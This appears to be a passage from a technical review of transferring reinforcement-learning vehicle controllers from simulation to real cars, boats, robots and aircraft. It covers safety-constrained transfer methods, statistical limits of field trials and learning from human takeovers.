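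### Leaving the dynamics to a conventional controller

The policy on the 17-ton vessel never commanded the engines directly. Steinecker and colleagues took this separation further on their car, where the learned policy drives a virtual car and conventional controllers make the real one follow. They first trained an agent by reinforcement learning, then trained a second network to predict the agent's next four seconds of driving. Every tenth of a second, the virtual car carries out the first step of that prediction, and the controllers drive the real car towards where the virtual car was one step earlier.

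The steering uses the Stanley controller, a method from a Stanford racing car of that name. In its basic form, the steering angle is

δ = ψ_e + arctan( ke / v )

where ψ_e is the angle between the car and the path, e is the sideways distance to the path, v is the speed and k is a constant. The controller needs no model of the tyres, because it keeps correcting whatever error it measures. A separate rule sets the acceleration:

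a = a_virtual + 1.5 × (distance behind the target point) + 1.0 × (shortfall in speed)

If the car is 20 centimetres behind and 0.1 metres per second too slow, the rule adds 0.4 metres per second squared. When the real car falls too far back, the virtual car waits one step, and when the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

The real car was 6.8 centimetres from its target point on average, measured along the direction of travel, and 50 centimetres at worst. The published results come from one drive, which followed the path and speeds of an earlier drive by a person, so the policy did not have to plan around traffic.

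Steinecker and colleagues argue that the method copes with changes in tyres, road friction and weather, but one drive could not test this. A feedback controller can compensate for somewhat less grip only while the tyres can still provide the force needed to follow the path. Taking a bend with a 20-metre radius at 11 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of about 6 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can provide at most 2.9, so the car would leave the path whatever the controller did. A planner trained on a model without tyre limits therefore needs another source of information about whether the road is slippery.

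Wu, Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (*TADPO*, 2026) trained a policy in simulation on an ordinary car, then ran it on a real two-ton off-road vehicle that turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The policy outputs a forward speed and a rate of turn, which mean the same thing on both vehicles, so the real vehicle's lower-level controls have to handle most of the difference between them.

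During training, a teacher policy received waypoints four metres apart, generated by a planner that was too slow to run on a moving vehicle. The final policy, the student, received only a camera image, waypoints 20 metres apart and basic measurements such as speed. It learned by trial and error and by copying the teacher, but it copied the teacher only where the teacher had earned more reward than the student was predicted to earn.

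The vehicle completed an 800-metre course of steep slopes and tight turns, averaging 12 km/h and staying within about 45 centimetres of the intended path on average. Wu and colleagues do not say how many times they ran this course. They made 12 runs on a 120-metre stretch with traffic barrels in the way, moving the barrels each time. The vehicle covered 71% of that distance on average.

Wu and colleagues report no success rate for the real vehicle, but its twelve runs averaged 71% completion. That is equivalent to about 8.5 complete runs, so at most eight can have reached the end and at least four must have stopped short. They describe the navigation as robust, which is generous for the obstacle course. They don't explain why runs ended early, whether the vehicle hit any barrels, or how often a person intervened.

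*Toward Real-World Autonomous Off-Road Driving with Reinforcement Learning* (Song, 2026), a thesis from the same project, proposes the reverse of Steinecker's division of labour. A conventional planner works out the long-range path at a low rate, and the learned policy handles the fast, low-level control. The policy can learn to react to rough ground that is hard to describe in equations, but it again depends on the simulated dynamics, which makes fitting and randomising them more important.

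### Small racing cars and underwater docks

Directly controlling a vehicle at its limits is a harder test of simulated dynamics. Budai, Széles and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained a policy for a small F1TENTH-type car with domain randomisation, random disturbances and preprocessing of the observations. They report that the real car drove safely even beyond the limit of its grip, which is notable because drifting policies that work in simulation often fail on physical cars. The result does not carry over directly to a full-size car, which is far heavier and has different tyres.

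Docking requires less speed but involves deliberate contact. In *From Simulation to Reality*, Bharti, Tunçay and colleagues (2025) trained a docking policy with TD3, an algorithm that can learn from actions another controller chose. Their "training wheels" approach first fills the algorithm's memory with demonstrations from a conventional controller, so that learning does not begin with random actions. The vehicle located itself with AprilTags, printed markers that resemble simple barcodes. The researchers report that real experiments validated the approach.

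Chaarani, Palomeras and Ridao (2026), in *Sim-to-reality adaptation for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to an underwater docking application*, describe that work as a notable early transfer to a BlueROV in a test tank. For their own vehicle, the Girona, they chose a detailed simulator over a fast one. They ran 20 copies of it with realistic collisions between vehicle and dock, and training took about three hours. They varied the starting positions and added position noise that grew with distance. At three metres the noise had a standard deviation of 25 centimetres while the dock was in view, and a larger one when it was not.

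The real vehicle docked in eight of ten attempts in a 19-metre-long tank, compared with over 90% in simulation. For safety, the team capped the vehicle's forces at 25% or 50% of the maximum, so it was also weaker than the simulated vehicle used in training. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether it did worse than in simulation, since eight successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%.

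The vehicle swung slightly from side to side as it entered the dock, both in simulation and in the tank. Chaarani and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to wriggle into place. That is possible, but the Kingfisher also swung about in both places when its policy was trained without the rate limiter. A comparison with a policy that docks without the wriggle would help settle the question.

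### What a few dozen trials can rule out

If a policy completes n independent runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. Ten clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. To show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. For an underwater orbit lasting a minute, that is 50 hours of continuous testing. For ship encounters lasting 20 minutes each, it is 1,000 hours.

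The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. The underwater robot completed 40 trials in Gazebo without a failure, which puts its failure rate there below about 7%, but it failed in 17% of its pond trials. Runs on the same day share wind, light and water conditions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of runs spread over a year. None of the trials with published counts included heavy weather or other traffic.

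When a human supervises the policy, a report of no collisions is of little use without the number of interventions. An operator who takes over early may prevent a collision, but nobody then learns whether the policy would have avoided it.

Published trials also tend to follow earlier tests and revisions. Batista and colleagues mention that their boat behaved significantly differently in preliminary trials than in simulation, which led them to improve the fitting and randomisation. Their results don't include those earlier runs. Although the final policies never trained on the water, the engineers had already learned from the real boat's failures.

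## Carrying a safety limit from simulation to the vehicle

A policy can meet its safety limit in simulation and break it on the vehicle. This happened with the policies that As and colleagues trained for a race car and a four-legged robot using ordinary domain randomisation. On the robot, each step with any joint in the outermost quarter of its range counted as 1 toward the limit, because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other. On the car, each collision with an obstacle counted as the car's kinetic energy at impact, so faster collisions counted more.

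The team tried a stricter limit in training, which brought the real car closer to the original limit but not within it. With a training limit of 0, the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that complied even in simulation. A stricter limit also makes the policy more cautious in every state, including those that the simulator gets right. The team also trained on a wider range of conditions, expanding the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still exceeded its limit in a more detailed simulator.

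### Penalising disagreement between simulators

As and colleagues' own method, SPiDR, makes the policy cautious mainly where randomised simulators disagree about what will happen next. It starts from a relative of the simulation lemma:

J_real(π) ≤ E[ J_ξ(π) ] + γL_C/(1 − γ) × E[ D_ξ(s, a) ]

J is the expected total cost, and ξ is the settings of one simulator. D_ξ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, roughly how far the simulator misplaces the vehicle. Unlike total variation, it stays small when the simulator is off by only a millimetre. L_C limits how much the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states.

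Since the gap builds up step by step, engineers can charge for it step by step, using a larger cost in training:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL_C/(1 − γ) × max_ξ D_ξ(s, a)

The added amount is always at least as large as the possible gap, so if a policy's expected total of c̃ in the simulators is within the limit, its real expected cost is too.

Nobody can calculate D_ξ without knowing the real dynamics, so SPiDR replaces it with a quantity that needs only simulators. At each step, the program gives the same state and action to n simulators with different settings and adds up the variances of their predictions:

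c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λv(s, a), with v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s_1,j, …, s_n,j)

Here s_i,j is the jth number in simulator i's prediction, such as a position or a speed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the simulators have different tyre friction and predict a car's next position in metres. On a straight, their predictions have a standard deviation of one centimetre, so the variance is 0.0001. In a hard bend, the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, so the variance is 0.04. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0.001 on the straight and 0.4 in the bend, so the policy learns to take the bend more gently.

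The extra computing is modest. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

The weak point is the step from D_ξ to v. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

max_ξ D_ξ ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where the C terms are constants, apart from factors that grow slowly with n. The last two terms shrink as engineers add simulators, but C₂ε doesn't. It depends on ε, the largest distance allowed between the real dynamics and the average of all the simulators. The measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real vehicle can do something that the simulators treat as impossible. The simulators therefore have to cover reality between them, and engineers can't confirm that from simulation alone.

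If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions can be similar but wrong, which makes the penalty too small. The proof excludes the extreme case of identical predictions by assuming that they always have some minimum spread. The method can still help when an effect is missing. In a simulated version of the race car task, the training cars had no tyre forces but the test car did. SPiDR kept the car within the safety limit, while the three methods compared with it did not. A plausible reason is that the simulators' predictions differ most during fast, sharp manoeuvres, when tyre forces also matter most.

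The added caution did not reduce performance much on the hardware. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling, and it lost about as much reward between simulation and reality as it did with ordinary domain randomisation. With a rival method called RAMU, the robot followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, As and colleagues trained RAMU on a single set of dynamics, so the lack of randomisation may explain much of that failure.

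The way the team chose λ weakens the claim of zero-shot safety. They first picked values that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then ran policies on the real machine, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the measured cost came close to the limit. They argue that the first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, and that later runs serve only to improve performance. But the theory gives no usable figure for "large enough", and each reduction puts a less cautious policy on the machine.

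### Adding a stage between simulation and reality

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a more realistic environment between the training simulator and the real robot. Tangri and Calliess describe the method as combining a high-fidelity intermediate stage with a learned shield, a type of safety filter. As and colleagues credit the work with strong tests on real robots but consider the computation required by the intermediate simulator a drawback. An intermediate simulator also can't reveal an error it shares with the training simulator, a limitation that Gazebo had in the Kingfisher trials.

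*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) belongs to the same line of research. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) observe that work on safe transfer typically assumes disturbances of limited size or controls only the expected total cost. They wanted a guarantee that the vehicle never leaves a safe region during a run. This is harder to preserve because a modelling error small enough to barely change an average cost can still push a vehicle that was just inside the boundary over it.

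### Using the structure of the vehicle

Rabiei and colleagues consider cascade systems, in which an inner part of the vehicle's motion affects an outer part but not the reverse. For example, a drone's tilt determines which way it accelerates, but its position has no effect on how it tilts. They train the policy on a simplified drone that reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a conventional controller tilts the body as commanded, much as Steinecker and colleagues' controllers made a real car follow a virtual one.

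If the policy's expected number of unsafe steps on the simplified drone is at most δ, then on the full drone

P(safe at every step) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + qD)/(1 − r)

The symbols are:

- e₀, the expected tilt error at the start;
- D, a limit on the expected total change in the commanded tilt over the whole run;
- r, the fraction of the tilt error that remains after each step;
- q, the error that each unit of change in the command adds;
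- L, the effect of a tilt error on the distribution of the drone's next position and velocity, in total variation.

The formula supports three sensible design choices: a faster controller, a level drone at the start, and a policy trained to change its commands smoothly. But the probability it guarantees can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose gusts randomly change the drone's horizontal speed by about one centimetre per second in each 0.05-second step. A tilt error of 0.01 radians changes the speed by half a centimetre per second in the same time, so L is about 20 per radian. Tilt errors totalling just 0.3 degrees over the entire flight then lower the guaranteed probability by ten percentage points.

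The guarantee covers only the lag between commanded and actual tilt. It assumes that the simplified model is exact once the tilt is right, so it doesn't cover an unmodelled steady wind or a wrong mass. The structure also doesn't automatically fit boats, because a rudder's force depends on the boat's speed. Speed would have to belong to the inner part along with the heading.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with its goal exactly on the edge of the forbidden region. They flew it from 100 starting points for each controller setting. The drone entered the forbidden region only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors.

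This supports the general point about tracking but doesn't test the formula. The published equations for the drone contain no random noise, so any tilt error gives a total variation of 1 and no finite L exists. The training rule was also looser than the theorem requires. It compared δ = 0.025 with the average discounted cost per step, while the theorem limits the expected total for the run. Ignoring the discount, an average of 0.025 allows five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight.

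### Testing a candidate on another policy's data

SPiDR and the cascade guarantee both depend on how closely a model matches the vehicle. Tangri and Calliess remove that dependence with a test called Dejavu. It needs a baseline policy that already operates safely in the real environment, which they call production. Engineers train a candidate policy in simulation, then use recordings of the baseline to estimate the candidate's cost before it acts outside the simulator.

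The estimate relies on importance weighting, which counts each recorded action more heavily if the candidate is likelier than the baseline to choose it. Suppose that a car approaching a junction can brake early, with a 1% chance of an incident, or late, with a 5% chance. The baseline brakes early 80% of the time and the candidate would do so 60% of the time. The recordings show an incident rate of

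0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018

Early braking gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and late braking gets 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted rate is

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.026

which is exactly the candidate's true rate. Nobody had to model the junction. The road, the tyres and the other drivers affect both policies' actions in the same way, so their probabilities cancel and only the two policies' own probabilities remain.

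Over a longer run, the weight for the cost at step t is the product of all the ratios up to that step:

ρ_0:t = ρ(s₀, a₀) × ρ(s₁, a₁) × … × ρ(s_t, a_t), with ρ(s, a) = π_candidate(a | s) / π_baseline(a | s)

The method's main practical problem is that these products can grow very large. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the baseline to take each action in a run, the weight after 200 steps (20 seconds at ten decisions a second) is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A single recorded run could then outweigh thousands of others, and the estimate would depend mostly on whether that run included an accident.

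The weights spread out even though ratios above and below 1 usually offset each other. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05. After 1,000 steps the average squared weight is about 12, so estimating a cost at that point takes roughly 12 times as many runs for the same precision. With ratios of 0.9 and 1.1, the figure is about 21,000. Discounting helps because costs late in a run count for little, but a candidate still has to stay close to the baseline to keep the number of runs practical.

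Dejavu therefore penalizes candidates in simulation for differing from the baseline. It also caps every cumulative weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments, because the statistical test needs an upper limit on the weighted cost. The cap can make a candidate look safer than it is, since it removes part of the cost from runs that the candidate would make more often. The guarantee assumes no weight reaches the cap. Engineers can check this with the retained mass, the average weight after capping, which is 1 if the cap never applies.

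### Knowing when to stop collecting data

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if engineers check once, on a fixed amount of data. If they check after every batch and stop at the first good result, the candidate has many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu uses a bound that is valid however often they check and whenever they stop.

The calculation works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The capital starts at K₀ = 1, and after run n it becomes

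K_n = K_n−1 × ( 1 + f_n(m − Y_n) )

where Y_n is the run's weighted cost on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and f_n is the size of the bet, chosen before looking at the run. With m = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, a run without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a run with a weighted cost of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.8.

If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, these bets are fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Engineers who accept a 5% chance of error can therefore promote the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20. In this example, that takes 62 runs in a row without any cost.

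The test remains valid when the gap between simulator and reality is larger, but it can require more data. Candidates from a poor simulator are more likely to be close to the limit or above it, so they need more data to pass or use up data and fail. The program stops early if the capital is growing too slowly to reach its target before the allotted data runs out. Stopping early can reject a safe candidate but never promotes an unsafe one.

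### Sharing a failure budget across updates

A 5% chance of error per test is too much for a system that engineers keep updating. Over 20 independent tests of unsafe candidates, the chance of at least one wrong promotion could reach 64%. Dejavu instead fixes a failure budget for the system's whole lifetime and releases it in shrinking shares:

1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + … = 1

In the experiments, the budget for wrong promotions was 0.075, so the first share was 0.0375 and the second was 0.0125. Another 0.025 covered the chance that the initial baseline was unsafe. The probability that the system ever deploys a policy above the cost limit is then at most 0.10, no matter how many updates follow.

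If each test's allowance only shrank, promotion would eventually become very hard, so Dejavu reuses allowances and recordings where it can. When a candidate passes, its test's allowance carries over to the next test. The overall limit still holds because promoting a safe policy uses none of the permitted failures, and if the promoted policy is unsafe, the failure has already happened. When a candidate fails, the baseline doesn't change, so the next candidate starts with the same recordings. After a promotion, engineers must collect new recordings from the new baseline.

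Dejavu must fix each test's allowance before that test's recordings begin, so it holds some of each share in reserve for later candidates. The first candidate gets 0.01875, half of the first share, and its capital must reach 53 to pass. In the running benchmark described below, the weighted cost can reach about 272 while the limit is 5, so even a run with no cost raises the capital by only 0.9%. A candidate that never incurred a cost would need about 430 runs of 1,000 steps each to pass.

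### Results in simulated production

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, training with 20 different random seeds on each. Both the "simulation" and the "production" environments were computer simulations. The production version had different physics, which made the training simulator too optimistic.

| Benchmark | A step costs 1 if the agent | Cost limit | Difference in production | Retained mass | Production steps used |
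|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | runs faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping | 0.80 | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | is in a hazard region or by a wall | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, 10% less to 5% more mass, 10–35% less damping, commands one step late | 0.92 | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | is on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.98 | 0.80 million |

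The values for retained mass and production steps are averages. HalfCheetahVelocity has a two-legged running figure, PointGoal has a simple robot that must reach a target, and IcyLake is a grid of 16 squares.

Dejavu stayed within its failure budget on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. HCPI, an older method that also tests candidate policies on a baseline's data, was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. SPiDR stayed safe without training on production data, although Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty on trial runs in each production environment. CPO, which learned directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

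Twenty seeds are too few to confirm a failure probability of 10%, since even 20 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Support for the 10% figure must therefore come mostly from the proof, but one of the proof's conditions did not hold exactly, because a retained mass below 1 means the cap applied.

If the cap left a retained mass of 0.80 at every step in HalfCheetahVelocity, the test could miss up to 20 units of discounted cost, four times the limit. The true error is probably much smaller, because an error that large would require every step lost to the cap to have the maximum cost. The retained mass also tends to be higher early in a run, when costs are discounted least. The measured costs of the deployed policies showed no sign of a serious error, but engineers can measure those costs only after deployment.

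### Using the test on a real vehicle

Collecting the required 9.57 million steps on a vehicle would take about 266 hours of driving at ten decisions a second. That is practical for a fleet of delivery robots but not for a research boat that someone has to supervise. Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data needed as the method's main limitation.

The baseline must also vary its actions at random. Importance weighting cannot use the baseline's data to evaluate an action that the baseline never takes, and most conventional controllers always give the same command in the same situation. Operators would therefore have to add some randomness to a controller they trust without making it unsafe.

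Another condition, which conflicts with ordinary engineering practice, is that the candidate must not depend on production data from the current baseline or on the results of earlier tests against it. Engineers lose the guarantee if they fit their simulator to last month's recordings, train a candidate in it and then test the candidate on the same recordings. To keep the guarantee, they would have to fit the simulator to older data or to separate experiments, and use the test recordings only for testing.

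The proof also assumes that runs are independent and that conditions never change. Boat trips on the same afternoon are not independent. Conditions change as tyres wear, weed grows on hulls and traffic varies with the season, so the proof gives no guarantee in November for a candidate that passed on summer recordings. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics and continuous operation without resets to future work.

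Dejavu also can't supply the first safe policy for a new vehicle. Engineers can apply the same betting calculation to the initial policy's own runs, but those runs take place before anyone has shown that the policy is safe. In the two larger benchmarks, the initial policy made 256 such runs.

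## Learning on the vehicle itself

A policy that trains on a real vehicle learns from the real tyres, water, motors and cameras, including the parts that its engineers don't understand. If the Kingfisher boat had learned on the water, every command would have passed through the rate limiter that its training simulator initially lacked, and the policy would have had to cope with slow thrusters before anyone knew why they were slow.

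Training on the vehicle itself produces data slowly, requires people to reset the vehicle by hand, and risks damage while the policy explores. At ten decisions a second, 20 minutes of driving gives only 12,000 steps. Batteries also run down, parts wear and the weather changes, so the vehicle may behave slightly differently by the afternoon. Engineers therefore try to use as few trials as possible.

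### A car on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a two-seat electric Renault Twizy to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They describe this as the first use on a full-sized car of deep reinforcement learning, which relies on multi-layer neural networks. A 2007 experiment had used reinforcement learning to make a car follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles.

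The network received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The reward was the car's forward speed, which adds up over time to distance, so the total reward increased the further the car drove without help. The driver's decisions to take over served as the definition of the lane, so nobody had to program one.

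To explore, the computer added noise to the policy's actions. Independent noise at every step would mostly make the steering wheel jitter, so the team used noise that carries over from one step to the next:

x_t+1 = x_t + θ(μ − x_t) + σε_t

Here ε_t is a fresh random number, σ sets its size, and θ sets how quickly the noise returns to its average μ. In the team's simulator θ was 0.6, so 40% of any deviation from the average carried over to the next step. Kendall and colleagues had to consider the safety driver as well as the algorithm when they chose these values, because small noise that returns quickly to its average is easier for a driver to anticipate, while larger noise lets the algorithm try a wider range of actions.

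After each episode, the driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane in about 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the computer made 250 updates from stored experience in about 25 seconds. The driver could also cancel an episode, for example when somebody else wanted to use the road. The computer then restored the network to its earlier state so that the policy wouldn't learn from a takeover unrelated to its driving.

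The best version learned in 11 episodes and about 15 minutes, then drove the whole road without a takeover. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The team trained the autoencoder on images from five episodes of random driving. A version that learned directly from the pixels took 35 episodes and 37 minutes and still needed one takeover, compared with 11 takeovers for driving straight ahead at constant speed.

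The best version covered only 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road. If that figure includes all its training, at least 54 metres of the final drive were new to it, which suggests it had learned something about lanes and not just memorised a route. But the published results are the best for each method, and one clean run of 250 metres is very little evidence of reliability. The team had first tuned the learning settings in a simulator, which saved many real trials.

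This kind of reward becomes less useful as the car improves, because takeovers are rarer and the computer has fewer mistakes to learn from. Kendall and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

### Getting more from each trial

In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a one-tenth-scale car to race from camera images, usually in less than 20 minutes of practice. The car practised without human help. If it hit something, or moved less than half a metre in three seconds, a simple program turned the front wheels to a random angle and reversed the car a short distance.

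The reward at each step was

r = v · g/‖g‖ − C_stuck 1[stuck] − C_collide ‖a‖ 1[‖a‖ > A]

where v is the car's velocity, g is the direction and distance to the next checkpoint, and a is the sideways acceleration. The first term is the speed towards the checkpoint. The others are penalties for getting stuck and for collisions, which the program recognised by a sideways acceleration above the threshold A. Each 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

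Much of the saving came from reusing stored data. Unlike the on-policy methods common in simulation, the car's off-policy algorithm could learn from the same step many times. The car sent about ten steps a second to a workstation, which made around 800 updates a second, or about 80 for each new step. Heavy reuse can make the network overestimate how good some actions are, so Stachowicz and colleagues trained ten separate estimates of future reward to limit the error.

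They also gave the algorithm a demonstration lap of each course, driven slowly by a person, which supplied half of the data in every later update. Finally, they pretrained the image-processing part of the network on recordings of a different robot that people had driven slowly outdoors. The table shows how changing these ingredients affected the results on a small indoor course with two hairpin bends.

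| Version | First lap (s) | Best lap (s) | Collisions in training | Collisions per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 117 | 10.9 | 126 | 2.7 |
| No slow lap | 239 | 16.0 | 206 | 22.9 |
| No advance training on images | 233 | 12.7 | 174 | 9.7 |
| Advance training on ordinary photographs | 50 | 19.7 | 168 | 6.5 |
| Estimated position instead of images | 274 | 12.7 | 190 | 12.7 |

The slow lap reduced collisions the most. It showed the car a way round the course, so the car spent less time hitting walls at the first bend. A person using the car's own camera to drive had a best lap of 11.1 seconds, and one who could watch the car from outside had a best lap of about 7.3 seconds.

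The full system had no collisions in its last five laps, but 126 before that. On a slippery 120-metre course, it still had about three collisions a lap at the end. A five-kilogram model car at the indoor speed cap of 3.5 metres per second has about 31 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h has almost 5,000 times as much. Stachowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no special safety measures for unfamiliar situations, which larger vehicles would probably need.

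Starting from a policy trained in simulation also reduces the number of trials needed on the real vehicle. However, many algorithms keep using a network trained in simulation to estimate future reward, and its estimates contain the simulator's errors. The first updates on the real vehicle can therefore make a good policy worse. Including some simulated experience in each update makes the change more gradual.

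### Learning from takeovers

On the Twizy, a human takeover only ended the episode. The method in *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses what the person does after taking over, and it trains an unmanned ground vehicle without any programmed reward.

Whenever the person overrides the policy, the computer stores both the person's action and the one the policy had chosen. It then trains its estimate of future reward towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the policy's. Steps without a takeover have no label, so they take their value from the step that follows:

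target = γ( Z(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) )

Z is the estimated value of the next action a′ in the next state s′, and the last term encourages the policy to keep some randomness. Suppose we ignore that term, γ is 0.9, and the policy would still choose the action that the person overrode. That action is worth −1, the one before it −0.9 and the one before that −0.81, so the policy also learns to avoid the actions that lead to the mistake. Once the policy has learned the person's response, the value at that point becomes positive and the earlier actions no longer have negative values.

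The policy starts with random weights, so the person does most of the driving at first. Li and colleagues report that learning was safe and efficient in simulation and on the vehicle, but acknowledge that constant supervision is demanding.

The labels are accurate only if the supervisor takes over at the right times. A nervous supervisor who interrupts a sensible lane change teaches the policy that it was bad, while an inattentive one lets mistakes be labeled as acceptable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording who was in control at each moment and how each attempt ended, because a run in which a person had to take over counts as assisted even if the machine finished it.

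Cutting corrections short can also do harm. In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), researchers limited how many frames of each human intervention a driving model could use. A limit of 1,500 frames made it drive much worse, possibly worse than the model they started from. Interventions in their data typically lasted 2,000 to 3,000 frames, and they suspect that shortening them made the model worse at estimating when a takeover was likely.

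Corrections are valuable because they show what to do after the policy has made a mistake. A good driver rarely drifts towards a kerb, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from it. DAgger, a widely used method, has an expert choose the right action in situations the learner got into. Without DAgger, one model's driving score fell from 35.6 to 12.7.

### Training on recordings from a fleet

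Customers' cars produce many takeovers. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from production cars with human-supervised driving systems in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. The team kept 11,162 recordings after removing incomplete ones. About 36% of the raw recordings concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance.

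The cars' model is trained offline on stored recordings, not while the cars drive, so it never tries an action to see what happens. This avoids dangerous exploration, but it also removes the main way trial-and-error learning corrects its own mistakes.

Suppose the recorded drivers only merged into gaps of two seconds or more. An offline algorithm that estimates rewards could rate a one-second gap as equally safe and faster, because the recordings contain no such merges to correct the estimate. Exploration on the road would expose the error when the driver behind had to brake hard, but a car trained offline carries it into its first evaluation, or into service. Training tends to favour actions whose rewards are overestimated, just as it favours policies whose performance is overestimated in simulation, so engineers usually keep the new policy close to the recorded driving.

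Practice can add a lot to offline training. Stachowicz and colleagues trained one policy on 15 minutes of expert driving on the small indoor course, with no practice of its own, and it never completed a lap. They tested only one algorithm on one course, and a production system starts from far more data, so the result doesn't show that offline training fails in general.

For takeovers, the simplest offline method is to copy what the car and driver did. Ren and colleagues point out two problems. Drivers often react late, so the model learns to react late, and they sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine. Their first remedy is to move the correction earlier. If p_t(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds after time t, measured from where it was at t, the new path is

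τ(k) = p_t(0.1k + Δ) − p_t(Δ), for k = 1 to 60

where Δ is a multiple of half a second. This takes the six seconds of driving that began Δ seconds later and slides them back to the car's present position. If the driver swerved around a street cleaner one second too late, a Δ of 1 gives a path that swerves in time. It can also produce nonsense. On a sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths turned too early and left the drivable area.

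The team therefore trained a second network to rank the shifted paths alongside variations of the car's own plans. It learned to give high scores to paths close to normal driving and low scores to the paths recorded in the six seconds before a takeover. If a driver took over needlessly, the highest-ranked path may be close to the car's original plan. A new path replaced the recorded one as a training target only if it scored clearly higher, and only in those six seconds. The team then retrained only the planning part of the driving model.

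In simulated scenes rebuilt from real driving, the success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, which means 37% fewer failures. Plain copying of the takeovers raised it to only 75.3%, or 15% fewer failures. But the scenes use Gaussian splatting, like those that trained RAD, and the published comparison includes no driving on real roads. The result is therefore stronger evidence that raw takeovers are poor training data than that the updated cars are safer.

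Other developers use fleet recordings for training in simulation. Ren and colleagues describe World Engine, which generates dangerous traffic situations from these recordings for further training, with reported improvements in road tests. Another system, DRARL, identifies the likely reason for a takeover and creates similar situations in a simulator. All of this work uses experience from real cars but confines any trial and error to software.

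### Learning in the air

Aircraft engineers have a stronger reason to let a controller learn during operation. If a fault changes how an aircraft flies, the model a conventional controller relies on may be wrong, and nobody has time to build a new one. Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a controller that takes about a minute of flight to learn how the aircraft responds. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe the first 21 trials on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes.

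The controller handled only one axis at a time. In some trials, it moved the elevator to match computer-generated commands for how fast the nose should pitch up or down. In others, it used the ailerons and rudder to match a commanded rate of roll.

The controller first needs a model of how the aircraft responds at that moment. It uses a simple one that describes changes from one step to the next:

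Δx_t+1 ≈ F_t Δx_t + G_t Δu_t

Δx is the change in the aircraft's measured motion and Δu is the change in the control surfaces. F describes how the motion continues by itself, and G describes how strongly the surfaces affect it. The controller estimates F and G from sensor data 1,000 times a second using recursive least squares, a fitting method that updates its answer with every new measurement and gradually discounts old ones. With the published setting of 0.99593 for pitch, a measurement a quarter of a second old has about 37% of the weight of a new one. The estimate can therefore follow a sudden change, but the method needs constant movement to learn from, so the team kept adding a small sinusoidal motion to the control surfaces.

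The controller then looks for the surface movements with the lowest expected cost:

V = Σ γ^k ( Q e_k² + R u_k² )

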